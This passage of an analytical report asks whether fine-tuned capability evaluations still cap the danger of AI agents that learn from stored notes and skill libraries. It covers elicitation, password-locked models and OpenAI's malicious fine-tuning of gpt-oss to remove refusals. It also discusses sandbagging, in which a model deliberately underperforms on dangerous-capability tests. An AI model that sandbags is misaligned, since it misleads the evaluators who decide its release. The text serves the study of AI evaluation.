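# Persistent memory in AI agents and the limits of fine-tuning as a capability bound

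## Weights, context and memory: what the question is

Persistent memory in an AI agent is text or code that the agent writes during one piece of work and reads again during a later one. It lets an agent get better at a job after release without anyone retraining its model. This complicates one way of judging how dangerous a model could become. Before a release, evaluators sometimes train a copy of the model for a dangerous task, such as breaking into computer systems, and treat the copy's score as a ceiling on what the released product can do. Whether the ceiling still holds for an agent that learns from its own notes depends on how learning from notes differs from training, most basically in where the learning is stored.

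### Weights, context and notes

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and normally stay the same once the model is in use. The text the model reads to produce an answer is its context, which includes the user's question, the conversation so far and any attached documents. The context window limits the length of this text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, mentions windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens.

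A change to either the weights or the context can change what the model does. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples and adjusts the weights until the model imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A law firm could fine-tune a model on ten thousand of its old letters to get its house style. It could also paste five letters into the context, and the model would probably pick up a good deal of the style. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged, so the style is lost when the session closes.

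A model on its own answers once and stops. An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The software sends the model a prompt, carries out any command in the reply, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. To repair a failing test, a coding agent may repeat this loop dozens of times, opening files, editing them and rerunning the test. Engineers call the software a scaffold or a harness, and they do not agree on where it ends. Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), largely because of this confusion. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output: the standing instructions, the code that passes the model's commands to tools, and the code that extracts a final answer from the reply.

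A memory store does not fit that definition well. It consists of files or a database that an agent reads and writes across sessions, so it contains model output that remains after a session ends. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, places it in the harness. Either way, it is a part of the agent that can grow after release while the weights and code stay the same.

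GitHub (2026) gives an example from Copilot, its coding assistant. An agent reviewing a change finds the same version number in the client code, the server code and the documentation. It stores a note that the three must match, with the file and line of each and why a mismatch would matter. When a later session starts on the same code base, the software puts the most recent notes into the prompt, so an agent about to change one of the numbers can update the other two as well. The feature is now on by default for individual subscribers on the Pro and Pro+ plans (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

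A skill library is a memory store of reusable procedures. An entry might be a page of instructions for tracking down a memory leak, or a script that does part of that work. The agent loads an entry when it is relevant to the task.

Written notes affect the model only through its context. Claude Code, for instance, starts each session with a fresh context window and loads the first 200 lines of the agent's index file, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is shorter. The agent opens its more detailed notes when it needs them. Learning from written memory is therefore in-context learning with a way to refill the context. Stored scripts are a partial exception, since the computer runs them and the model only has to call them at the right time.

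### What evaluators measure

In the everyday sense, an evaluation is a test that gives an AI system an input and grades the output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one in which a coding agent must fix a login page that lets users in with an empty password, and automatic checks then confirm that the page rejects empty passwords. Such a test measures the model and the harness together.

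Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluators choose the measure, such as the number of hidden backdoors a model slips into company code each month, and build a practice task that resembles it. They then get the best performance they can on that task, which is called elicitation, and extrapolate to the real setting. Without elicitation, a low score is ambiguous, because the model may be unable to do the task or may just have failed on that attempt with that prompt. Evaluators elicit by rewording prompts, adding tools, and fine-tuning the model on the task itself. The idea of a capability ceiling comes from fine-tuning.

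Redwood Research restricts its analysis to "stationary" deployments, in which the models and their environment stay fixed. It suggests treating a real deployment as a series of stationary periods and evaluating the models again for each one. An agent with a memory store does not obviously meet this condition, because the files it reads change even while its weights stay fixed.

### Four levels of learning after release

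How a system changes through use depends on where its experience is stored. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) distinguish a frozen system from three levels of continual learning, CL1 to CL3.

| Level | What experience changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | It does not carry over even to the next question | A model that answers every query separately |
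| In-context (CL1) | The context | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes account of a correction made earlier in the conversation |
| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, skill libraries, an agent's note files |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or the way the system's parts fit together | Across sessions | Experimental systems that keep training while in use |

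A single system can combine several levels. For example, a coding agent with notes combines CL1 and CL2. Under this scheme, neither one-off fine-tuning by a user nor a new version from the developer counts as continual learning, because the system does not adapt continuously by itself in either case. The evaluators' specially trained copy therefore does not belong to CL3. Once its training stops, it has different weights but no longer learns between sessions.

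Not everyone would call the storage-based level learning. Fazl Barez, a co-author of the Pacchiardi paper, used a narrower definition a few months earlier in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). There, continual learning means that the weights change during use, and a chatbot that recalls a user's name is only looking something up. Barez separates the two because the owner of a memory store can delete a harmful entry, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This is a good argument about repair, but it has little bearing on a capability ceiling, which concerns how well the agent performs while the notes are in place.

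The paper also gives a formal description that covers all the levels. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the internal state of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$. The state includes everything that past experience could have altered: earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights, other settings. When an input $x$ arrives, the system draws its output from the probability distribution

$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x),$$

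where the dot stands for any output that the system could produce. After each turn an update mechanism moves the state, using the input, the output and whatever feedback the environment returned. For a frozen system $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ at all times, so the distribution depends on the input alone, and a test on Monday is as good as a test on Friday. For the others, the same question can have different likely answers in different sessions.

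The state of an agent with notes can be divided into the weights $\theta$, the memory store $m$ and the current context $c$. In-context learning changes only $c$. Storage-based learning also changes $m$, which persists after $c$ empties at the end of the session. Parameter-based learning changes $\theta$.

### Capability, knowledge and affordance

Suppose evaluators test a coding agent with an empty memory, and a company then uses it on one code base for three months. On its first day, the agent spends an hour finding out that the tests pass only when a certain database is running. It writes this down, and from the second day on it starts the database first. By the end of the third month, it has several hundred notes and does the company's work faster and with fewer mistakes than it would have when it was tested. Even so, it may not have become more *capable* in the sense that matters to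 somebody worried about cyberattacks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's general behaviour by its capabilities, meaning what it can potentially do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Planning many steps ahead is a capability, and so is skill in a particular field such as chemical synthesis. A habit of refusing certain requests is a propensity. They treat factual knowledge separately, as specific pieces of information in the state, such as an API key (a password that one program uses to gain access to another) or a customer's billing record. They also distinguish affordances, which are the tools, permissions and connections that make actions possible. The EU's code of practice for AI developers makes a related distinction. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must consider a model's propensities and affordances as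 well as its capabilities when they search for sources of risk.

The three months of notes can contain all of these, or at least traces of them. "The tests need the database" is knowledge. If an administrator gives the agent access to the live servers in the second month, that access is an affordance, though the note on how to log in is knowledge. The notes might also include a general routine for finding faults that appear only when two programs run at once, which would help on code the agent has never seen. If the agent can follow the routine but could not have worked it out unaided, it has gained something much closer to a capability, even though its weights have not changed.

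Current products seem to store mostly knowledge of one environment. Copilot's notes about a code base can be used only in that code base and expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026). Claude Code keeps a separate memory for each project. Its notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections and approved approaches, current work and deadlines, and where to find outside information. It doesn't save anything it could work out from the code, including debugging fixes. Some of the corrections might help elsewhere, but most of the notes would be useless at another company.

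Local knowledge can still raise an agent's score. In GitHub's comparison on real users, developers accepted 90% of the code changes that Copilot's coding agent proposed with memories, against 83% without. The memories were all notes about the code base at hand, so a new general skill is not needed to explain the gain. The acceptance rate also does not show whether the agent completed harder tasks than before.

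Skill libraries are more likely to hold capability. Hugging Face describes skills as portable between agents, and gives the example of a package for investigating a bug, forming a hypothesis and writing a fix. An agent could build a library of such skills from its own successes on one company's code, and the library could then be used on another's.

### The question

Write $S(\theta, m)$ for the agent's score on some dangerous task when it has weights $\theta$ and memory $m$. Before release, the evaluators fine-tune the model for that task, which turns $\theta$ into $\theta^{*}$, and they measure $S(\theta^{*}, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty memory. The company's agent keeps the weights $\theta$ and accumulates notes. The fine-tuning bound is then the claim that

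$$S(\theta^{*}, \varnothing) \;\geq\; S(\theta, m) \quad \text{for every memory } m \text{ that the agent could come to hold.}$$

Taken literally, the claim that fine-tuning bounds an agent's capability is false for some tasks. If the task is to get into a particular server, an agent whose notes contain the password will succeed, while a fine-tuned copy that has never seen the password may well fail, however good it is at hacking. Evaluators can fairly reply that a password is knowledge and they were measuring capability. They could give the copy the same password and permissions and rerun the test.

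The harder question is whether an agent with unchanged weights can learn from its own experience to do something that the fine-tuned copy cannot, when both have the same facts and permissions. One reason to doubt it is that fine-tuning can use thousands of examples chosen for the task under test, while the agent can read only as many notes at a time as fit in its context window, and few of its notes will concern anything dangerous. But evaluators have to fine-tune on data that exists before release, and the agent's three months of trial and error come afterwards. A model may also use the same experience differently when it reads about it than when it is trained on it.

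Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the objection that fine-tuning before release already shows what a system might become. They agree that the aim is similar, but reply that current practice ignores specific information about the future deployment. This is true, and it helps explain why the test misses a password in a memory file. But an evaluator who knew nothing about the deployment could still have a valid ceiling, provided that fine-tuning raises the score further than any notes would. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, and depends on how the evaluators fine-tune and what they take the resulting score to show.

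## How fine-tuning during an evaluation is used to cap capability

To set a ceiling on a model's capability, evaluators must argue from what it did in a test to what it will fail to do later, in conditions nobody has seen yet. Redwood Research sets out such an argument in detail, and the fine-tuned copy of the model is only one part of it.

### From a feared harm to a score

A developer might worry that its coding agent could break into company networks. It might measure this risk by the number of networks the agent could enter in a month. Testing this directly would be illegal, so the developer elicits the best score it can on a proxy task, perhaps breaking into practice servers with planted weaknesses, and extrapolates from that score. Even with an exact upper bound on the agent's practice score, the developer would underestimate the risk if real networks were easier to enter.

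The developer cannot test future attackers, so in the elicitation step it tests a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, which Redwood Research calls a bounding adversary. Sometimes the stand-in replaces human users, who might write clever prompts, build better tools or retrain the model. In human-bounding elicitation, a red team (people hired to play the attacker) tries all this first. Whether this works depends mostly on how the red team's labour and skill compare with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch lone terrorists, but no red team can stand in for all the world's machine-learning researchers.

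In generalization-bounding elicitation, the developer replaces the model itself with a stand-in built to behave about as badly as the real model might. The developer does this because something in real use might bring out dangerous performance that never appeared in the test, for instance because the model was holding back.

Before an agent starts, a skilled attacker could fill its memory store with methods that work. The agent could also fill the store with notes from its own work, and these could eventually bring out a capability that no test did. Redwood Research sets aside the second possibility by assuming a stationary deployment.

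### Why fine-tuning should give a ceiling

Developers can elicit a model's capabilities with little effort by prompting a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to comply with every request. This is enough if they can list the reasons the model might underperform and have grounds to think the training removed them. The hardest reason to rule out is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on the tests that matter most and performs normally elsewhere.

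Developers fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself to counter sandbagging. They train it on some of the tasks and test it on the rest. The test score is a ceiling on the model's capability if two conditions hold. First, a model that would hold back on the test tasks must also hold back on the training tasks, where training can affect that behaviour. Second, training must remove the behaviour, which requires that holding back lowers the reward. Redwood Research thinks removal is plausible because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model may learn from only a few examples, just as it needs very few to stop refusing requests.

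Fine-tuning can miss some of a model's capability for simple reasons, through either the choice of training tasks or the reward. If ten dangerous tasks are split into five for training and five for testing, a model could sandbag on just one of the test tasks, and the training would not correct it. A reward based on human demonstrations can also favor worse performance. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so an agent trained to work like the humans might do worse than one that kept its own approach.

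All of this concerns underperformance, the gap between what a model can already do and what it shows. An agent that works out a fault-finding routine in its third month of use was not underperforming on the earlier test, because it did not have the routine yet. To cover that case, evaluators need the stronger claim that training a model directly on a task raises its score higher than later experience could. The claim is plausible, because evaluators can aim the training closely at the task they are worried about.

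### Hidden abilities and post-training gains in 2024

Researchers know of few natural cases in which prompting missed an ability that a model had, so it is hard to check whether fine-tuning finds such abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created artificial cases in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training also unlocked abilities that they had hidden behind a different password.

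If the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, fine-tuning left performance below the level the model reached with the password, however many demonstrations it saw. In many cases where good demonstrations were missing, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability, provided that the researchers could recognise a good answer and the model's initial attempts were not too bad.

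Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt that supplies the capability does not count as reasonable. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary. This definition is important for agents with memory because an agent's memory can amount to a dictionary that the agent compiled itself. The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning recovers what is already in the weights, but the definition excludes what such a memory adds. Greenblatt and colleagues also state that fine-tuning does not help to estimate the gains from tools, scaffolds, or very large training runs that teach a model something new.

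In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, published elicitation guidelines that tried to account for some of these gains. METR recommends that evaluators at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and that they give it the best scaffold they have. Evaluators improve the resulting agent on one set of tasks, score it on another, and examine why it fails. METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy, general fix, such as when the model refuses a task or lacks a fact about how its tools work. Evaluators either correct spurious failures or count those runs as successes. "Real" failures, such as muddled reasoning about a technical concept, still count as failures.

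METR counts a failure as real if the model lacked facts, hints or advice specific to the task, because no single piece of text in the prompt would fill such gaps on every task. This is sensible for a model that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, but an agent with a memory store collects this kind of advice and can look up what it needs for each task. METR described its categories as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

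The guidelines also call for a safety margin above the measured score, to allow for later improvements. To see how large this margin should be, METR tested agents on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's further training and 30% after it. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to raise an agent's capability dramatically after competent fine-tuning, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

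The experiment could not have measured much of memory's effect. METR's tasks allowed only one submission and gave no feedback, which METR notes ruled out methods such as Reflexion, in which an agent writes down what went wrong and tries again.

### The gpt-oss test

The most thorough published use of the method is probably OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company released in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain the model, so testing only the released version would miss the harm it could do after retraining. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the larger version of gpt-oss for harm before testing it, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure and millions of dollars'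 worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. For biology, they trained it to alternate between reasoning and searching the web, using a mixture of public and internal question sets. In early experiments, it lagged furthest behind experts in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

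For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or server to retrieve a hidden string. The model had a terminal with security tools, and a browser in which the researchers blocked sites containing solutions. They reserved the professional-level challenges and five "cyber ranges", small simulated networks in which an attack takes a chain of steps, for the final test.

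The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level, the point at which its rules require safeguards before release. In biology they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
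| Finding errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek; below the expert level of 54% |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | Level with the open models, within noise; above the expert level of about 20% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Above the open models, as gpt-oss was before the extra training |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with browsing |
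| Professional capture-the-flag | Lower | Slightly above the original gpt-oss, within the margin of error |
| Cyber ranges, without hints | Both 0% | None |

The researchers then tried to raise the scores further. In biology, letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not help. In cybersecurity, they tried supervised training on another model's successful solutions, and they had gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next actions. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

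All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, but the test is still an example of a careful case for a capability ceiling. Wallace and colleagues trained directly on the dangerous subjects with far more resources than most attackers have, and the obvious extras added little, as one would expect near a limit. For the release decision, it was enough that the retrained model stayed close to what other models could already do, so an exact ceiling was not needed.

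The cybersecurity failures that Wallace and colleagues observed seem less reassuring for an agent that keeps notes, because most had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged when its tools would time out, wasted time on slow commands, ignored hints and dropped promising approaches too early. Reinforcement learning on 264 challenges did not fix these problems. An agent with a memory file might record some of these lessons for later use, such as "long scans get cut off, run them in pieces". But gpt-oss might not have acted on such a note, given that it ignored hints.

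Wallace and colleagues' estimate for repeated attempts also assumes that the agent remembers nothing between tries. Extrapolating from their results, they calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An agent that recorded why earlier tries failed might need far fewer, because its tries would not be independent. Wallace and colleagues say that their scaffolds were basic, and that other researchers had raised performance with scaffolds that help an agent keep track of its state and delegate work.

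### What developers claim for the method in 2026

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they wanted to understand the "ceiling" for misuse of gpt-oss. Four months earlier, however, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, had described any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. OpenAI repeated this wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The company adds safety margins, and it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

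AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such tests is to set an upper bound. That seems right about what the release decision requires, since a company that releases a model because it is not dangerous enough to need safeguards is relying on an upper bound, whatever it calls the test score. OpenAI's upper bound is the score plus the margin, which is a matter of judgement.

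The *Preparedness Framework* also matches elicitation to the access an attacker would have, for example by fine-tuning if the company will release the weights. Many agents with memory run on closed models. For these models, it calls for the best available scaffolds and a model that hardly ever refuses, but does not explicitly call for training on the dangerous task. Evaluations may therefore lack the fine-tuning bound for the same agents whose memory would put it in doubt.

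Developers of open-weight models rely more heavily on fine-tuning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. They want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and they consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before release. They argue that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds".

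*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental support for this bound. The paper compares attacks that change a model's weights or internal activity with attacks that work only through its input. Fine-tuning attacks tended to succeed at least as often as held-out input attacks, including private ones from the UK AI Security Institute. This is close to a direct test of the bound, since notes also reach a model through its input. But an attack prompt is usually a trick to get past a safeguard, while an agent's notes may contain three months of lessons about how to do a job.

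Anthropic has moved away from tests fixed in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, and its recommendations for the industry call for a strong overall argument for safety. The company's record suggests why a test score alone is unreliable. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's public change log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had left out techniques as basic as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

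### Objections to the ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reject upper bounds altogether in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a test can prove a model has an ability, but that failing it is little evidence the model lacks the ability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several.

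The example is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it looks, because the model that scored 5% had not been trained for the task. It does show that a change outside the weights can multiply a score, and notes are also outside the weights. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model may be half-competent at several parts of a dangerous job and then learn the missing parts from its context, and that evaluators have no good way to predict when this will happen. They add that if systems come to learn new abilities on their own, it no longer makes sense to think of them as having a fixed set of abilities. Fine-tuning does not solve this problem for methods that no human has discovered, since "We can't train on examples we don't have."

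Their "cannot" is too strong if it means that evaluators should never act on an estimated ceiling. They accept that tests can in principle establish what human attackers could do with a current model, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at eliciting its abilities, and they mention access to fine-tuning as one of the evaluators' advantages. The objection is strongest when the model itself finds the new ability, with no red team to find it first.

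Redwood Research raises a narrower problem about learning over long periods. Developers might take a model that learns by updating an internal state as it works and train it on jobs that last days. Its skill at learning on the job might then carry over to jobs that last a month. The developers may be unable to train it on month-long jobs directly, because the standard training methods for such models are known to break down over very long sequences. The model could then learn for a month in real use, but its developers would have no way to make it show this in a test. They also could not check their elicitation with a password-locked model, since that requires knowing the full level of the hidden ability.

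An agent with memory files works differently because its long-term state is text on a disk, but the practical difficulty is similar. Training an agent directly to improve over three months would require running it for three months to get one graded attempt. Developers can train on shorter periods and hope the skill carries over, but they can find out how far it does only by watching the agent over the longer period.

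### What the bound needs when the agent keeps notes

Neither Redwood Research nor OpenAI lists the conditions under which a fine-tuned score would cover an agent with memory. The following is a reading of what their argument requires. Let $D$ be the evaluators' training data and $E$ the experience that the agent gathers after release. Fine-tuning on $D$ gives the weights $\theta^{*}_{D}$. Fine-tuning on $E$ would give $\theta^{*}_{E}$, although nobody needs to do it. The agent keeps its original weights $\theta$ and turns $E$ into notes $m_{E}$. The bound holds if

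$$S(\theta^{*}_{D}, \varnothing) \;\geq\; S(\theta^{*}_{E}, \varnothing) \;\geq\; S(\theta, m_{E}).$$

The left-hand inequality requires the evaluators' training data to be at least as informative about the dangerous task as what the agent meets later. The data need not contain the same facts, and reinforcement learning helps because the model learns from its own trial and error. But the model can only practise in environments the evaluators have built. Wallace and colleagues had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real-world zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. An agent that maintains a company's live systems for months could encounter such flaws.

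The right-hand inequality is a condition on extraction. It requires training on a body of experience to raise the score at least as much as reading notes on it does. The limited context window favours training, but models do not generalize the same way from text they read as from text they train on. The gpt-oss work gives a small reason for caution, because supervised training on a stronger model's successful solutions did not improve gpt-oss at all. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether it would have done better with a few of those solutions in its context window.

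These two conditions are enough for an agent that keeps its original weights. They are not strictly necessary, as very good data could make up for poor extraction, and a safety margin could absorb a small shortfall in either. If the deployed system can combine further training with memory, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can arrange, the bound has to satisfy another condition:

$$S(\theta^{*}_{D}, \varnothing) \;\geq\; S(\theta^{*}_{D}, m) \quad \text{for every memory } m \text{ that the system could come to hold.}$$

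The fine-tuned score caps capability only if memory adds nothing to it. This would be true if the fine-tuned copy had already learned every useful routine the notes could contain, but it is harder to believe when the copy still fails many of its test tasks, particularly by losing track of time or giving up early. The evidence that extras add little comes from voting, choosing among several actions, and METR's tools and prompts, none of which carries lessons from one attempt to the next.

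## How stored experience raises an agent's performance

Several groups have built agents that carry lessons from one attempt to the next, and have measured how much the agents improved. *Memento-Skills* (2026), by Huichi Zhou, Siyuan Guo and colleagues, describes one of these agents in enough detail to follow it through a single task.

### Once around the loop

The agent keeps a skill library, in which each skill is a folder of instructions, prompts and helper scripts. The library starts with five simple ones, for jobs such as searching the web. On every task, the agent goes through the same five steps:

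1. *Observe.* The agent receives the task, together with general tips that it saved after earlier failures.
2. *Read.* A router, which is a small separate model, picks the skill that looks most useful. If none fits, the agent can write a new one on the spot.
3. *Act.* The language model works on the task with the chosen skill in its context.
4. *Feedback.* A judge, which is another call to a language model, marks the answer right or wrong. In the experiments, the judge has the correct answer to compare against.
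5. *Write.* The agent updates its record of how often the skill has succeeded. After a right answer it stops there.

After a wrong answer, the agent adds a tip to its list. A language model then reads the full record of the attempt and the judge's reasons, and identifies the skill most responsible for the failure. Another model call rewrites that skill's files, adding a warning or a different approach. If the skill has failed too often for a patch to be worthwhile, the agent restructures it or writes a new one. The system generates a test for the changed skill and restores the old version if the skill fails. The agent then retries the task, up to a fixed number of times.

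Suppose the agent gets a historical date wrong because it relied on the first web page it found. The model that diagnoses errors traces this one to the web-search skill, and the rewriter adds a line about checking dates against a second source. The next time a question involves a date, the router will probably load that skill, and the language model, with its weights unchanged, will read the new line before it starts.

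The agent also has to find the right skill, which gets harder as the library grows. With keyword search, the agent solved 50% of a set of test tasks. With an off-the-shelf model that matches texts by meaning, it solved 79%. Zhou, Guo and colleagues then trained that matching model to prefer skills that work over skills whose descriptions merely sound right, and the agent solved 80%. So part of the system was trained even though the language model's weights were frozen, but that training added only about one percentage point.

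### How behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

An agent's policy is the probability that it takes each possible action in each situation. With $\theta$ for the weights and $m$ for the memory store, as before, the policy described in *Memento-Skills* is

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \sum_{e \in m} \rho_m(e \mid s)\; p_\theta(a \mid s, e).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action and $e$ is one entry in the store. The router picks entry $e$ with probability $\rho_m$, and the language model, given $s$ and $e$, takes action $a$ with probability $p_\theta$. The weights appear only in $p_\theta$. When the agent writes to its store, $m$ changes, which changes the policy on the left but not $p_\theta$.

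Take again the coding agent whose tests need a running database. Suppose the model starts the database first 90% of the time when it has read a note about this, and 10% of the time when it has read some irrelevant note. On the first day all its notes are irrelevant, so the probability is 0.10. On the second day the store contains the right note, and the router finds it 80% of the time. The probability is now

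$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The formula makes the policy a weighted average of what the frozen model would do after reading each entry, so no store can produce an action that the model would never take whatever it read. This is not much of a limit in practice, because clear enough instructions can get a capable model to do almost anything, provided it is able to follow them. For the fine-tuning bound, the question is how well the model will do with the best entry it will ever have, whereas an evaluator who tests the agent with an empty store learns only how well it does with no entry.

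An earlier theory, Memento 2, supplies a formal guarantee for the loop. It treats the store as part of the agent's state, so that what happens next depends only on the present state, and standard results from reinforcement learning apply. One of them limits how far the agent's expected total reward $V$ can fall short of the best achievable:

$$\sup_{s}\,\bigl|V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi_m}(s)\bigr| \;\leq\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bigl(\varepsilon(r_m) + \delta_m\bigr).$$

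$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The radius $r_m$ is the farthest a new task can lie from the nearest stored entry. $\varepsilon$ is the error the model makes in applying an entry to a task that far away, and $\delta_m$ is the error from retrieving the wrong entry. As the agent stores more entries, the gaps between them shrink and both errors should fall.

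The guarantee is informative only when the two errors add up to less than $1-\gamma$, because if every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, two policies can never differ in value by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. *Memento-Skills* cites shrinking gains over successive rounds of practice as a sign that its agent is converging. Shrinking gains fit the theory, but they would also fit an agent that had run out of easy questions.

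### Four kinds of store

An agent can store its past experience as raw transcripts, distilled lessons, cases to retrieve or executable skills, and the choice affects which part of the process is difficult.

An agent that stores raw transcripts keeps everything and rereads it all for each new task. Nothing is lost in summarising, and no retrieval step can fail. But the transcript takes up more of the context window with every task, and the model has to find the useful parts itself each time.

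A distilled lesson is much shorter than a transcript. After a task, the agent writes down a rule or adds an entry to a running playbook, and later reads that instead of the transcript. The risk shifts to when the agent writes the lesson, because it must then decide what mattered. If it draws the wrong lesson from a failure, it can no longer check the transcript to correct the mistake.

Agents that work from past cases keep a record of each episode and look up the ones that resemble the present task. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, describe a system in which each record contains a guess at what the user wanted, a short script of what the agent did and a score for how useful the record has been. The score changes when the agent reuses the record. In simplified form, the update is

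$$Q \leftarrow (1 - \alpha c)\,Q + \alpha c\, r,$$

where $Q$ is the record's score, $r$ is the reward on the new task, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $c$ is the system's confidence in the reward. A past success that keeps misleading the agent therefore sinks in the ranking, even though it was a success at the time. The software then puts the best-ranked records straight into the context. An agent with a skill library may have to notice for itself that a skill applies.

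Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, require a skill to be a separate package that the agent loads only when the situation calls for it, and to explain how to do something rather than record a fact or log what happened. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, write that memory lets a model recognise something it would otherwise have to recall, while skills let it assemble a procedure from ready-made parts.

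Reflexion, from 2023, was an early system built on written lessons. In Voyager, from the same year, an agent playing Minecraft built up a library of programs that had worked.

How broadly a stored memory helps an agent depends on its content as well as its format. Skills seem the most natural place for a general ability to accumulate, but a script can be usable only on one company's servers, while a one-line lesson such as "check the units before you compute" can help almost anywhere.

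### Raw history against purpose-built memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these stores on the same problems. The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including forecasting sales, playing poker and finding free channels in a radio band. In each, the agent solves a series of problems that share some hidden structure.

In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose tables and columns have uninformative names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher when it uses fewer. An agent that remembers what the columns mean can soon skip most of these queries. Halfway through the task, the table names and some formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes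 wrong.

A high score on such a task could come from learning or from a strong model. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues run each agent a second time as a stateless baseline, which means the same agent on the same problems with nothing carried over from one to the next. The gain on problem $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{sf}} - r_t^{\text{sl}},$$

the reward with history (stateful) minus the reward without it (stateless). To compare different tasks, they divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

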